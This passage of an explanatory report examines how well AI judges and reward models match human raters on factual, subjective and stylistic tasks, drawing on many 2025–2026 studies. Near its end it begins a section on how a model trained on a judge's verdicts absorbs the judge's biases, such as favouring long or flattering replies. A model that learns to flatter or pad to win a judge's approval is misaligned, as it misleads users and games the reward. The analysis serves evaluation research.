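The margin $\varepsilon$ favors the model because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. The researcher then repeats the comparison for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the model is closer on 15 of 100 examples, the person is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.80 and $\rho^h$ is 0.85. With the margin for experts, the model must score reliably above 0.65, and 100 examples are enough to show that it does. With the margin for crowd workers, it must score reliably above 0.75, and 100 examples are not enough. Passing therefore means that a model is an acceptable substitute given its price, though it may be slightly worse than the person it replaces.

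Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. With a plain instruction, however, no model passed on MT-Bench, the dataset behind the 80% claim. GPT-4o matched the majority label there 68% of the time but did not beat any of the three experts. This does not show that GPT-4o was worse than the experts, because each expert had labeled only about 82 examples and each example had only about two labels.

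Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapted the idea for datasets in which different people label different items. Their test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. If $R_h$ is the alpha for the all-human panel and $R_m$ the alpha for the mixed one, the model passes when

$$R_m > R_h - 0.1\,(1-R_h)$$

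in at least 95% of the draws. If people's alpha is 0.40, for example, the mixed panel's has to stay above 0.34.

Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, 35% of the 201 model-dataset pairs passed. This rose to 47% when each model used whichever prompt worked best, though choosing the prompt after seeing the results somewhat favors the models. Gemini-3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17.

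The results depended more on the task than on the model. On a dataset about loneliness, people agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with the best AI judge lowered alpha to 0.61. On a dataset about persuasion, alpha fell from 0.31 to 0.18 even with the best AI judge. For preferences between assistant responses, it rose from 0.28 to 0.33 with Gemini-3.1 Pro but fell to 0.24 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

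Passing the test was linked to accuracy on an image dataset with known correct labels, where Omar and colleagues could check. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### Near human level when the criteria are clear

AI judges do best when they compare a response with a correct answer or a specific rule. Han and colleagues had 54 models and three trained annotators grade 1,994 answers to questions about documents, with a reference answer alongside each. An answer scored 1 if it fully covered the reference, 0.5 if it partly covered it, and 0 if it failed or contradicted the facts. Agreement between pairs of annotators averaged a kappa of 0.801.

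Half of the models, 27 in all, reached the study's top tier. Han and colleagues classed 23 of them as "human-like" because their average kappa fell within one standard deviation of the human average. The other four agreed with people even more. The "human-like" label is inexact because the standard deviation is unreliable, having been calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of the three annotators. The kappas themselves are stronger evidence, and the best was 0.813, almost the same as the human average.

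Two studies report similar results for other well-defined tasks. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares AI judges' scores for proposed scientific laws with those of five experts. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compares an AI judge's decisions about whether responses break a stated rule with those of six people.

| What the judge graded | Kappa, judge with people | Kappa, people with each other |
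|---|---|---|
| Answers against a reference (best model) | 0.813 | 0.801 |
| Scientific laws: memorization | 0.77 | 0.62–0.88 |
| Scientific laws: validity | 0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Scientific laws: structure | 0.84 | 0.74–0.90 |
| Whether a response breaks a rule | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The comparison for scientific laws slightly favors the AI judges. Researchers compared each AI judge with the experts' combined verdict, but compared each expert with other individual experts. A combined verdict contains less random error, so it is easier to match.

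A judge that usually agrees with people can still make a small, consistent error. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol checked how completely four models recalled facts. It agreed with graduate annotators on 90% to 93% of responses and ranked the models in the same order. But it gave all four a higher rate of complete recall than the annotators did, by 1.4 percentage points on average. This error has little effect on a ranking, but grading more responses would not remove it.

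### More subjective judgments

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares a relatively objective standard with more subjective ones on the same answers. Three people and five AI judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Task quality was the objective standard, since raters could check whether an answer met the task's requirements. The researchers classed linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (made-up claims) as subjective. The table shows average correlations.

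| | Judge with person | Person with person | Judge with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.418 | 0.474 | 0.530 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.207 | 0.357 | 0.356 |
| Hallucinations | 0.239 | 0.364 | 0.349 |

The judges reached 88% of the human level on task quality, but only 58% on linguistic acceptability and 66% on hallucinations. On the last two, they agreed with one another about as much as people did, so a developer who checked only agreement between AI judges would have seen no sign of a problem.

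The choice of comparison could also have hidden the judges' shortfall on task quality. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared the judges with the average of all three people, the correlation rose from 0.418 to 0.519, apparently above the human figure of 0.474. It rose only because the average was an easier target than the one used for the individual people.

These results come from a single objective standard and only five judges, some of them old by 2026. They also varied by language. In Telugu, the judges agreed with people almost as much as with one another, but in Bengali they agreed with people far less.

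AI judges' agreement with people was similarly weak on legal reasoning. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges scored analyses of European Court of Human Rights cases, and their scores correlated with the average of three human annotators at 0.16 to 0.33. The annotators were within one point of each other on a five-point scale at least 87% of the time, but their alpha for comprehensiveness was only 0.09. Alpha can be low despite such close scores when most scores fall in a narrow range, because near-agreement is then likely by chance.

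Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a more favorable view of AI judges in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* They study emotional support, where they put the correlation between human raters at about 0.45. They argue that people's ratings are too inconsistent, and too dependent on who the raters are, to serve as a fixed standard. Five AI judges from different model families reached correlations of 0.47 to 0.63 individually and about 0.84 as a group. On this measure, good AI judges have already reached the human limit, so comparing them with more individual raters may reveal little about their quality.

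The high correlations, however, measure agreement among AI judges. The correlation with human ratings of real support conversations was about 0.40, and only 0.15 on a measure that handles tied scores better. Those ratings were self-assessments, which may not reliably predict how independent readers would score the conversations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not replace a study in which people apply the same rubric.

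### Why five people can beat a better judge

A simple example shows how a judge can do better than each person and worse than a group of them. Suppose that one reply in each pair really is better, and that each person picks it 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

An AI judge that is right 80% of the time agrees with one person at a rate of

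$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$$

The judge therefore agrees with a person 62% of the time, more often than a second person would (58%). But a majority of five people is right 84% of the time, more often than the judge. The figure is 78% for three people and 90% for nine.

A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. In this example, a perfect judge would agree with each person 70% of the time. The same reasoning applies to correlations. Suppose each rater's score combines a shared view of quality with independent noise, and two raters correlate at 0.45. A judge that captured the shared view exactly would correlate with each rater at $\sqrt{0.45}$, or about 0.67. The judges in Huang and colleagues' study reached 0.40, close to the 0.45 of a single rater but well below 0.67. The comparison is rough because the 0.40 and 0.45 come from different sets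 of ratings.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) report figures close to those in the example. GPT-5.5 judged ten pairs of research reports written by an automated system. Fifty people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each judged one pair, so every pair had five human verdicts. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. GPT-5.5 also matched the experts' majority verdict on eight of the ten pairs.

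If each expert was right 70% of the time, as in the example, 68% agreement implies that the judge was right 95% of the time. But with only ten pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from 54% to 80%. The low end implies that the judge was right 60% of the time, less often than a single expert, while the high end is above the 70% agreement that even a perfect judge could reach. The result is encouraging but too imprecise to show that GPT-5.5 judged these reports better than one expert would.

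Adding people helps because their independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but an AI judge called several times may repeat the same mistakes. If the judge in the example always picks the wrong reply in the same 20% of pairs, perhaps because the worse reply in each is longer, the majority verdict of five calls will be right 80% of the time, the same as a single call. Huang and colleagues found that repeated scores from one judge varied only about a fifteenth as much as scores from different judges. Calling the same judge again would therefore remove only a small part of the error.

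Different judges can correct some of each other's mistakes. Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the scores of up to five AI judges and tested whether the result was closer to the average of two people than a third person's scores were. Two judges together did better than the third person on task quality, but all five together still did worse on linguistic acceptability and hallucinations. The researchers projected that adding more similar judges would never close these gaps, although the one for hallucinations would become very small. People could also combine their scores, so matching one person is a lower standard than matching a panel.

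People share mistakes too. If everyone chose correctly on the same 70% of pairs and wrongly on the rest, two people would always agree, and five would be no more accurate than one. Real groups fall between that extreme and complete independence, so a panel of five will usually improve on one person by less than five independent judges would.

### When people reasonably disagree

The example assumes that one reply is better for everyone. Suppose instead that 60% of readers always prefer a brisk answer and 40% always prefer a warm one. Two random readers then agree 52% of the time. A judge that always chooses the brisk answer agrees with a random reader 60% of the time, so it appears to do better than a person, even though it is always wrong for the 40% who prefer a warm answer.

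Adding raters would measure the 60–40 split more precisely but would not resolve this kind of disagreement. Asking the same people again would help distinguish taste from noise. In the earlier example, where people make independent mistakes, a person would repeat their choice only 58% of the time, while readers with settled tastes would nearly always repeat theirs.

Most tests of AI judges reward agreement with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test gives the annotators' majority label or, for scores, their average. Omar and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations with two groups of annotators. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool.

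The researchers also tested this on DICES-350, a set of conversations that people of different ages, genders, races and levels of education had rated for safety. Four models passed when they pooled all the annotators. Only Gemma-3-12B also passed separately in all 13 demographic groups, while the other three failed among Latinx annotators. A pooled result can therefore hide a possible problem that a developer ought to investigate. The failures are not firm evidence that those three models misjudge what Latinx users consider safe, because a model is more likely to fail by chance at least once in 13 tests than in a single test.

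Passing a replacement test means little when people barely agree with each other. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass once alpha, a measure of agreement between people, fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below 0.2, mainly those for images, video and speech.

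A judge can also express uncertainty instead of choosing a side. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "Unknown/Hard to Say" to questions about court opinions. They did so more often when the three human annotators had split. For most models, the most common mismatch was the model giving this answer when an annotator had taken a side. An ordinary agreement score counts that as an error, even when the model has correctly identified a question on which people disagree.

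Anthropic's early work on AI feedback partly solves the problem of readers who disagree, because it recorded the judge's probabilities instead of only its final choice. If 60% of readers preferred a brisk answer, a judge that gave that answer a 60% probability would describe the split accurately. But to serve both groups, the developer would still need to know which readers want which answer.

### Experts, crowds or users

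The choice of human raters also affects how good an AI judge appears. Han and colleagues' annotators studied model examples and had to reach 80% accuracy in a trial of 350 tasks before they could continue. This training makes sense for checking answers against a reference, but the human kappa of 0.801 therefore measures agreement among people who had learned to apply the same rules. Untrained readers would probably agree less.

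Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of ordinary users as well as graduate students. The users were on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 agreed with their votes 87% of the time excluding ties and 64% including them. These users were judging answers to their own questions, so they knew what they had wanted. But Zheng and colleagues give no figure for agreement among Arena users, so we can't tell whether another person would have predicted their votes better than GPT-4 did.

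People may also change their verdicts when they reconsider them. When the MT-Bench raters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4's judgments may have revealed mistakes the raters had missed, or they may just have been persuasive. If they were just persuasive, using the revised choices as the reference would make GPT-4 look like a better judge than it is.

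Experts are the best reference when a judgment depends on knowledge most people lack, such as whether a proof is valid. Users are the better reference for whether a reply gave them what they needed. Crowd workers cost less than experts, so a developer can collect enough of their judgments to average out noise, but they may miss technical errors and their tastes may differ from users'. If a developer averaged a curator's and visitors' scores for the museum exhibit, an AI judge could score well overall by agreeing with the visitors, even if it accepted invented artifacts.

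## Can AI judges recognise good style, tone and writing?

AI judges are good at noticing how a text is written and can often apply a clear standard of tone nearly as well as experts. They are less reliable at deciding which of two competent texts is better, and many prefer a model's prose to a skilled writer's.

Tests of whether AI can judge style include different tasks, and results differ widely between them. Suppose a model writes several drafts of a shop's email apologizing for a late delivery. A judge could detect a feature, such as whether a draft mentions a refund. It could apply a stated standard, such as the shop's guideline that an apology should accept responsibility without making excuses. Or it could pick the better of two drafts that both follow the guidelines.

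### Detecting a feature

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what judges notice separately from what they prefer. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and asked 21 language models which response in each pair was better. The models also compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and level of detail, one attribute at a time and with each pair shown in both orders. These comparisons took about 183 million calls.

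Two judges agreed about which response had more of a given attribute 85.9% of the time when they chose different winners, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same one. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which of two responses about working out at home was better. All 19 found one response more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the other more insightful.

These percentages somewhat overstate how often judges agree, because they leave out two judges that depended heavily on the order of the responses and count a comparison only if each of the two judges gave the same answer in both orders. With all 21 judges, 85.9% becomes 83.6%. Judges can also agree with each other and be wrong. Seven people who compared 23 selected pairs also agreed more often about attributes (92.3%) than about winners (62.1%), but this doesn't show that they notice the same things as the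 models.

Agreement was much lower on some attributes that take knowledge to assess. Judges that chose different winners agreed 64.2% of the time about factual accuracy and 66.0% about whether the final answer was correct, compared with 91.5% about harmfulness. This may be partly because judges that disagree about correctness often choose different winners, so these cases include an unusually high number of disagreements about correctness.

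AI judges are also poor at measuring features that a program can count, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and punctuation. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, found AI judges much less reliable at scoring these features than at scoring content, and used a short program to calculate them instead.

### Applying a stated standard

Some of the best results for AI judges come from rating conversations about personal problems. In *When Large Language Models Are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Groh and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowd workers and language models rate 200 real conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The raters used four frameworks from psychology, communication research and language processing, each of which divides empathic communication into components that can be assessed separately.

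The experts and the models each supplied 3,150 ratings, and the crowd workers supplied 2,844. On all four frameworks, the models came close to the experts' level of agreement with one another and were more reliable than the crowd workers. The experts agreed well overall, but less so on components that were vague, complex or more subjective. A written framework therefore seems to help people and models in the same way, by specifying what to look for.

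Huang and colleagues' less encouraging result on emotional support doesn't necessarily contradict this. They compared AI judges with self-assessments, whereas Kumar and colleagues' experts applied a framework to other people's conversations. A reply can meet all of a framework's criteria for empathy and still fail to comfort the person who receives it.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. Candidates have to write a judgment. An AI judge's marks for the models' judgments matched the official examiners' on style but not on legal substance, which seems to reverse the usual worry about style.

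The likely explanation is that legal judgments follow stylistic conventions. An AI judge can compare a judgment's structure and formal language with many examples, but it needs to know the law to notice that a well-written argument cites the wrong provision. One exam with a few models is limited evidence that style is not always harder for an AI judge to assess than substance, but it fits the low agreement about factual accuracy in Cao and colleagues' study.

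Naming a standard isn't enough if the judge lacks the knowledge to apply it. Mukherjee and colleagues' judges, for example, may have done poorly on linguistic acceptability because they were less proficient in some of the Indian languages than the human raters.

### Choosing between two good texts

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a test that pairs texts with no obvious faults. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to prompts in 51 categories, including poems, speeches, fan fiction and cover letters. An automatic screen discarded about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt.

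Eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then scored responses from 0 to 3 after eight hours of training. A 3 meant the response was creative and good enough to publish, and a 2 meant it was competent but predictable. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

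Fourteen general language models acting as judges chose the annotators' favorite 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random choice. Four ordinary reward models, which assign a score without explanation, averaged 52.7%. A small reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing did best.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 61.0% | 56.0% |
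| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary reward models, average of four | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, a reasoning reward model | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, a reasoning reward model | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a reasoning reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require explicit reasoning. The evidence for this is weak, because only one of the three models scored 81.8%. The other two also reason before choosing, but in English neither beat the best ordinary reward model, which scored 62.6%. General models that reason at length did no better than those that don't. The average for ordinary reward models is also uncertain, since two of the four have almost identical English results in every genre, which may be a copying error.

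The 81.8% still shows that the annotators' choices are predictable. If each annotator were right 70% of the time, as in the earlier panel example, even a perfect judge would match the majority of three only 78% of the time. One model did better than that, so noisy labels can't be the main reason most judges stayed near 50%.

Results varied greatly by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 80.0% of English poetry pairs and 34.8% of English script pairs. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 25 poetry pairs and 23 script pairs, so the true rate for scripts could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 55%. But 13 of the 14 general models scored below 50% on the scripts. Either these few scripts were unusual, or the judges shared preferences that the annotators didn't have.

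Another test of creative writing looks much more favorable to AI judges. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) took pairs of stories from Reddit and used readers' upvotes as the measure of quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model they tested, agreed with readers on 73% of 2,480 test pairs. Reward models they trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because 73% is the result for the best general model and 53.9% is an average over fourteen models. The best general model in Ying and colleagues' English test reached 68.7%. The remaining difference could come from the texts or the labels. Ying and colleagues object that upvotes also reflect popularity and timing, which Fein and colleagues tried to correct for when they chose their test pairs. But upvotes record the reactions of people reading stories for pleasure,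 while four trained annotators represent a much narrower group of English readers.

### The same observations, weighed differently

If judges mostly notice the same things, their different choices must come partly from how much each thing matters to them. Cao and colleagues estimated this by predicting each judge's choices from its own comparisons of attributes. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\right)$$

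where $d_k$ is $+1$ if response A has more of attribute $k$ and $-1$ if B does, $w_k$ is the weight of that attribute, $b$ is any general lean toward A, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function that also appears in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose two judges agree completely on how warm and how specific two apology emails are, with email A warmer and email B more specific. In this invented example, the first judge gives warmth a weight of 0.8 and specificity a weight of 0.5. The total is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, which gives A a 57% chance of being chosen. The second judge uses weights of 0.4 and 0.9, so the total is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 and A's chance is 38%. The first judge is therefore more likely to choose A, and the second is more likely to choose B, because they weigh the same qualities differently.

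Each judge's estimated weights were stable, with a reliability of at least 0.91 when Cao and colleagues estimated them separately on two halves of the data. Weights from different judges correlated at only about 0.61 on average. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The people or models behind the public datasets also had different priorities. Longer responses tended to win in the Nectar dataset and lose in PPE Best-of-K.

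These weights describe a pattern in the choices, not the process inside the model. Attributes such as warmth and empathy overlap, so a high weight for one may partly reflect the other. The attributes also don't fully account for the choices. When two judges had both judged at least 20 attributes consistently and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

Cao and colleagues then fitted new weights to each dataset's own labels, leaving the judges and their attribute comparisons unchanged. On test pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Excluding one dataset, whose marked style differences made its labels especially easy to predict, reduced the gain to 4.0 points. The new weights therefore removed about a sixth of the disagreement. The rest could come from noise in the labels, mistakes in the attribute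 comparisons, or qualities that a weighted sum of 87 comparisons cannot represent.

### When one of the writers is a model

A judge that averages near 50% may be unable to tell good writing from bad, or it may strongly prefer the worse writing on some of the data. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) combined five existing datasets into the Writing Quality Benchmark, which has 4,729 pairs. They tested general models, a reward model they had trained themselves, and the AI-text detector Pangram, which judged each pair by picking the text that looked less like AI output.

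| Dataset | Texts compared | Pairs | GPT-4o | o1 | o3 | Pangram | Trained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI | 1,120 | 7.5% | 25.8% | 67.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Art or Artifice | Human and AI, or two AI | 144 | 56.2% | 67.4% | 85.4% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
| LAMP | AI drafts, some with expert edits | 1,206 | 37.8% | 39.8% | 41.4% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Style Mimic | Two human | 300 | 47.7% | 68.7% | 67.5% | 47.3% | 67.3% |
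| LM Arena | Two AI | 1,959 | 55.4% | 56.7% | 59.6% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Average of the five | | | 40.9% | 51.7% | 64.3% | 65.0% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o scored 7.5% on Synthetic Mirror, far below what guessing would produce. It could clearly tell the texts apart, and it chose the AI one more than nine times out of ten. OpenAI's o1 also favoured the AI texts, though less strongly. It did well on Style Mimic, which pairs passages by award-winning authors with creative-writing students' imitations of them. The average of 51.7% combines a bias toward AI prose with a reasonable ability to choose between two human texts.

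The detector Pangram got a perfect score on Synthetic Mirror, which is possible only if the benchmark nearly always counts the human text as better. A judge can therefore get a perfect score by identifying which text a human wrote, without any sense of quality. When both texts were human, Pangram did no better than chance.

This matters for the trained reward model because much of its lead over o3 comes from its 99.8% on Synthetic Mirror. Without that dataset, the reward model averages 67.9% and o3 averages 63.5%, which reduces the lead from 10 points to about four. However, the reward model learned more than detection, since it scored 67.3% on Style Mimic, where the detector failed.

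Chakrabarty and colleagues trained the reward model on paragraphs that language models had written and professional writers had then edited. They had 1,282 pairs of original and edited paragraphs and used 1,000 for training. The model learned to predict which version had been edited and what score, from 1 to 10, the writers had given each version. Collecting edits is an efficient way to gather expert preferences, because an edit records both a judgment and the reason for it.

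To test the model on new writing, the researchers had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B write 100 drafts of fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy. Fine-tuned versions of the same models then produced 20 edits of each draft. Nine professional writers ranked the original draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit with the highest reward score, with three writers judging each set. The highest-scoring edits had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best, compared with 2.09 for the random edits and 2.26 for the original drafts.

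Across all pairs, the reward model agreed with the writers 66% of the time, or 72.2% when its scores differed by more than a point. An individual writer agreed with it only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, and 80% when they were more than three points apart. The gap between scores is therefore a useful indication of how much better one text is. Whether the model had reached expert level can't be judged from the 66% alone, without knowing how often the writers agreed with one another.

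The crowd results show that not everyone shares the experts' taste. The trained reward model did best overall on the benchmark but scored only 51.0% on the LM Arena pairs, which the public had voted on. All three general models in the table predicted those votes better. If the public's votes are partly a matter of taste, training a judge to agree with professional writers may make it worse at predicting what other readers like.

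### Is the expert's text always better?

Newer AI judges also prefer AI writing in academic papers. Li and colleagues removed one section from a published paper, such as the abstract or the conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both the writers and the judges. When asked only which section was better, they preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they graded with rubrics that a model had written for each paper, they preferred the AI version every time.

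This is partly because the rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that the section should convey, so a section earned marks by mentioning as much of the paper as possible. Human authors leave most of that material for other sections. The judges may have applied the rubrics correctly and still rewarded a habit that many readers would dislike.

Li and colleagues therefore searched for better rubrics. They began with general instructions for writing a rubric and measured how much higher the human sections scored than the AI sections. Another model read the scores and the judge's comments, revised the instructions to increase that difference, and repeated the process. They used 32 sections from eight papers to develop the instructions and 20 sections from five others to test them. On the test papers, the human sections' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 out of ten, while the AI sections'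 average fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

Under the new instructions, 35% to 40% of the marks were for keeping to the purpose of the section. For an abstract, for example, that meant including no details of the method and no exact results. This is a defensible preference, but not a general rule of good writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues' abstract would lose marks for giving the exact size of their benchmark and several accuracy figures, though a busy reader may appreciate them.

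The procedure assumes that the human section is better, but this may not always be true. Li and colleagues chose the 13 papers for this experiment from 400 by having Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rate their writing, so an AI judge determined which human writing counted as expert. Researchers also don't always write well, and a model that has read the finished paper may summarize it more clearly than an author who rushed the abstract to meet a deadline.

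No human reader in the study compared the published sections with AI ones. The researchers did compare sections by two models, one trained with the new rubrics and one not, and preferred the trained model's sections 16 to 2. This is evidence that the rubrics can help improve that model, but not that the published sections were better than those by Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A search for rubrics that rank human text first might find signs of human authorship instead of quality. Li and colleagues checked for this by applying the rubrics to papers of different quality. The human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poor ones, as expected if the rubrics measure quality. However, the quality ratings appear to come from Muse Spark 1.1 again, which makes the check less independent.

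Later results are harder to reconcile with the assumption that human sections are always better. Li and colleagues produced three successive sets of rubrics, each aimed at the remaining weaknesses of the model they were training. On the second set, eight of the ten models they tested scored higher than the human authors, which suggests that either human sections aren't always better or the rubrics don't measure quality. Li and colleagues ranked the models by their lowest score on the three sets, so a model couldn't come first by doing well on only one.

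The assumption is safer for fiction, where Li and colleagues used novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners and asked models to continue a scene. The novelists already scored 0.16 points higher under the original rubrics, and revising the rubrics increased their lead to 2.77. The result still depended on the judge. With the improved rubrics, GPT-5.6 scored the novelists well above the model, but the smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored the model's continuations higher.

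Chakrabarty and colleagues made a similar assumption in one experiment. They added passages by award-winning authors to the training data with a score of 10, and published work by creative-writing students with a score of 7.5. The retrained reward model then gave other passages by award-winning authors a median of 8.9, and texts that language models wrote from brief prompts between 4.8 and 6.6. This shows that the model could recognize such authors' writing in passages it hadn't seen, but it doesn't show that readers would rate the passages the same way.

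### Why more preference data did not help

If taste is hard to learn, training on far more examples of it might help. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried this with about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users vote on answers. They trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters to predict which answer had more votes, then tested them on other kinds of data.

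More data helped all three models recognize answers with deliberate flaws, such as an inserted factual error or a polished reply to the wrong question. On questions with known answers, more data helped the largest model on every test, the 7-billion-parameter model on some, and the smallest on none. On subjective preferences, the error of all three models soon stopped falling and sometimes rose, whether the labels came from Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4.

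Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' judgements of style diverged from the test labels during training. In the forum data, the preferred answer is usually the longer one. Early in training, a model already identified the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. Further training mainly improved accuracy on the pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. The model was learning to rely less on length, while many users and AI judges continued to favour longer answers.

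To test this explanation, the researchers modelled each choice using both the difference $D$ between the reward model's two scores and differences in style (length, lists, headings and bold text).

$$R = \alpha D + \beta_1 Z_1 + \beta_2 Z_2 + \beta_3 Z_3 + \beta_4 Z_4$$

They chose $\alpha$ and the $\beta$ values to predict the test labels as well as possible. If users favor long answers, a positive $\beta_1$ accounts for this, so the reward model isn't penalized for ignoring length.

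After this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on two of the three subjective tests. Additional training data still brought no improvement, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open. The trained annotators' labels are particularly hard to reconcile with their explanation that length and formatting were hiding progress, because the correction barely changed the results on those labels.

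Error may also be a misleading measure when readers disagree. Suppose 60% of readers prefer the warmer of two emails. A reward model that predicts a 60% chance that a reader will prefer the warmer email has an average penalty of 0.67. One that predicts a 90% chance has a penalty of 0.98, although both models choose the same email. A model's error can therefore rise as it grows more confident with training, even if its choices get no worse.

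When Wang and colleagues used the reward models to choose among 256 responses to each prompt, the benefit of more data depended on how the choices were graded. On AlpacaEval, where the AI judge's instructions don't define the best response, the 72-billion-parameter model peaked after about 600,000 training pairs. On Arena-Hard, where the instructions favour helpful, relevant and concise answers, it kept improving up to about 10 million pairs. The apparent limit on learning taste may partly reflect a mismatch between the tastes of StackExchange voters and those of the people or models doing the grading.

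The forum data was also useful as preparation for further training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, with and without training it on the forum data first. The model correctly predicted 66.7% of Chatbot Arena users' choices with the forum training and 64.8% without it, so it evidently couldn't learn everything about what Arena users like from the annotators' comparisons alone either.

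### How far the three tasks explain the results

The results conflict partly because the tasks differ. Kumar and colleagues gave their judges components of empathy to look for, while Ying and colleagues asked theirs to choose between two poems or speeches, with no fixed way to weigh creativity against emotional force. Unsurprisingly, AI judges did better on the first task. The Polish exam also fits this explanation if we consider the judge's knowledge of the subject as well as the type of task.

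Difficulty alone, however, cannot explain results well below 50%, because a judge that found two texts equally good would be right about half the time. OpenAI's o3 was right on only 41.4% of the LAMP pairs but on 85.4% of the Art or Artifice pairs, although both datasets ask which text is better. Professional writers remove clichés and unnecessary explanation when they edit AI drafts, so a judge that likes explanation can tell the two versions apart but will often prefer the unedited draft.

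A written standard can correct those priorities only if it is the right standard. Li and colleagues' first rubrics reduced taste to a list of checks, and the judges' preference for AI text became stronger. The shop in the earlier example could have the same problem. If its guidelines reward every mention of refunds, discounts and delivery times, the highest-scoring apology may be one customers find tiresome.

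The shop still needs data on what those customers prefer, but it may not need much. In Cao and colleagues' tests on three datasets, most of the gain from adjusting a judge's priorities came from the first 128 to 256 labels. A few hundred customers' choices might therefore correct a judge that already detects the right qualities but weights them wrongly, although they would do little for one that can't tell whether the promised refund is real.

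## What happens when a model is trained on an AI judge's errors?

A model trained on an AI judge's verdicts learns the judge's errors along with its good judgments, and training can turn a slight bias in the judge into a constant habit in the model. Random errors mostly cancel out, but a judge that consistently favors long or flattering replies pushes the model toward such replies. Human ratings can have the same effect, as OpenAI found in 2025.

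### The main biases

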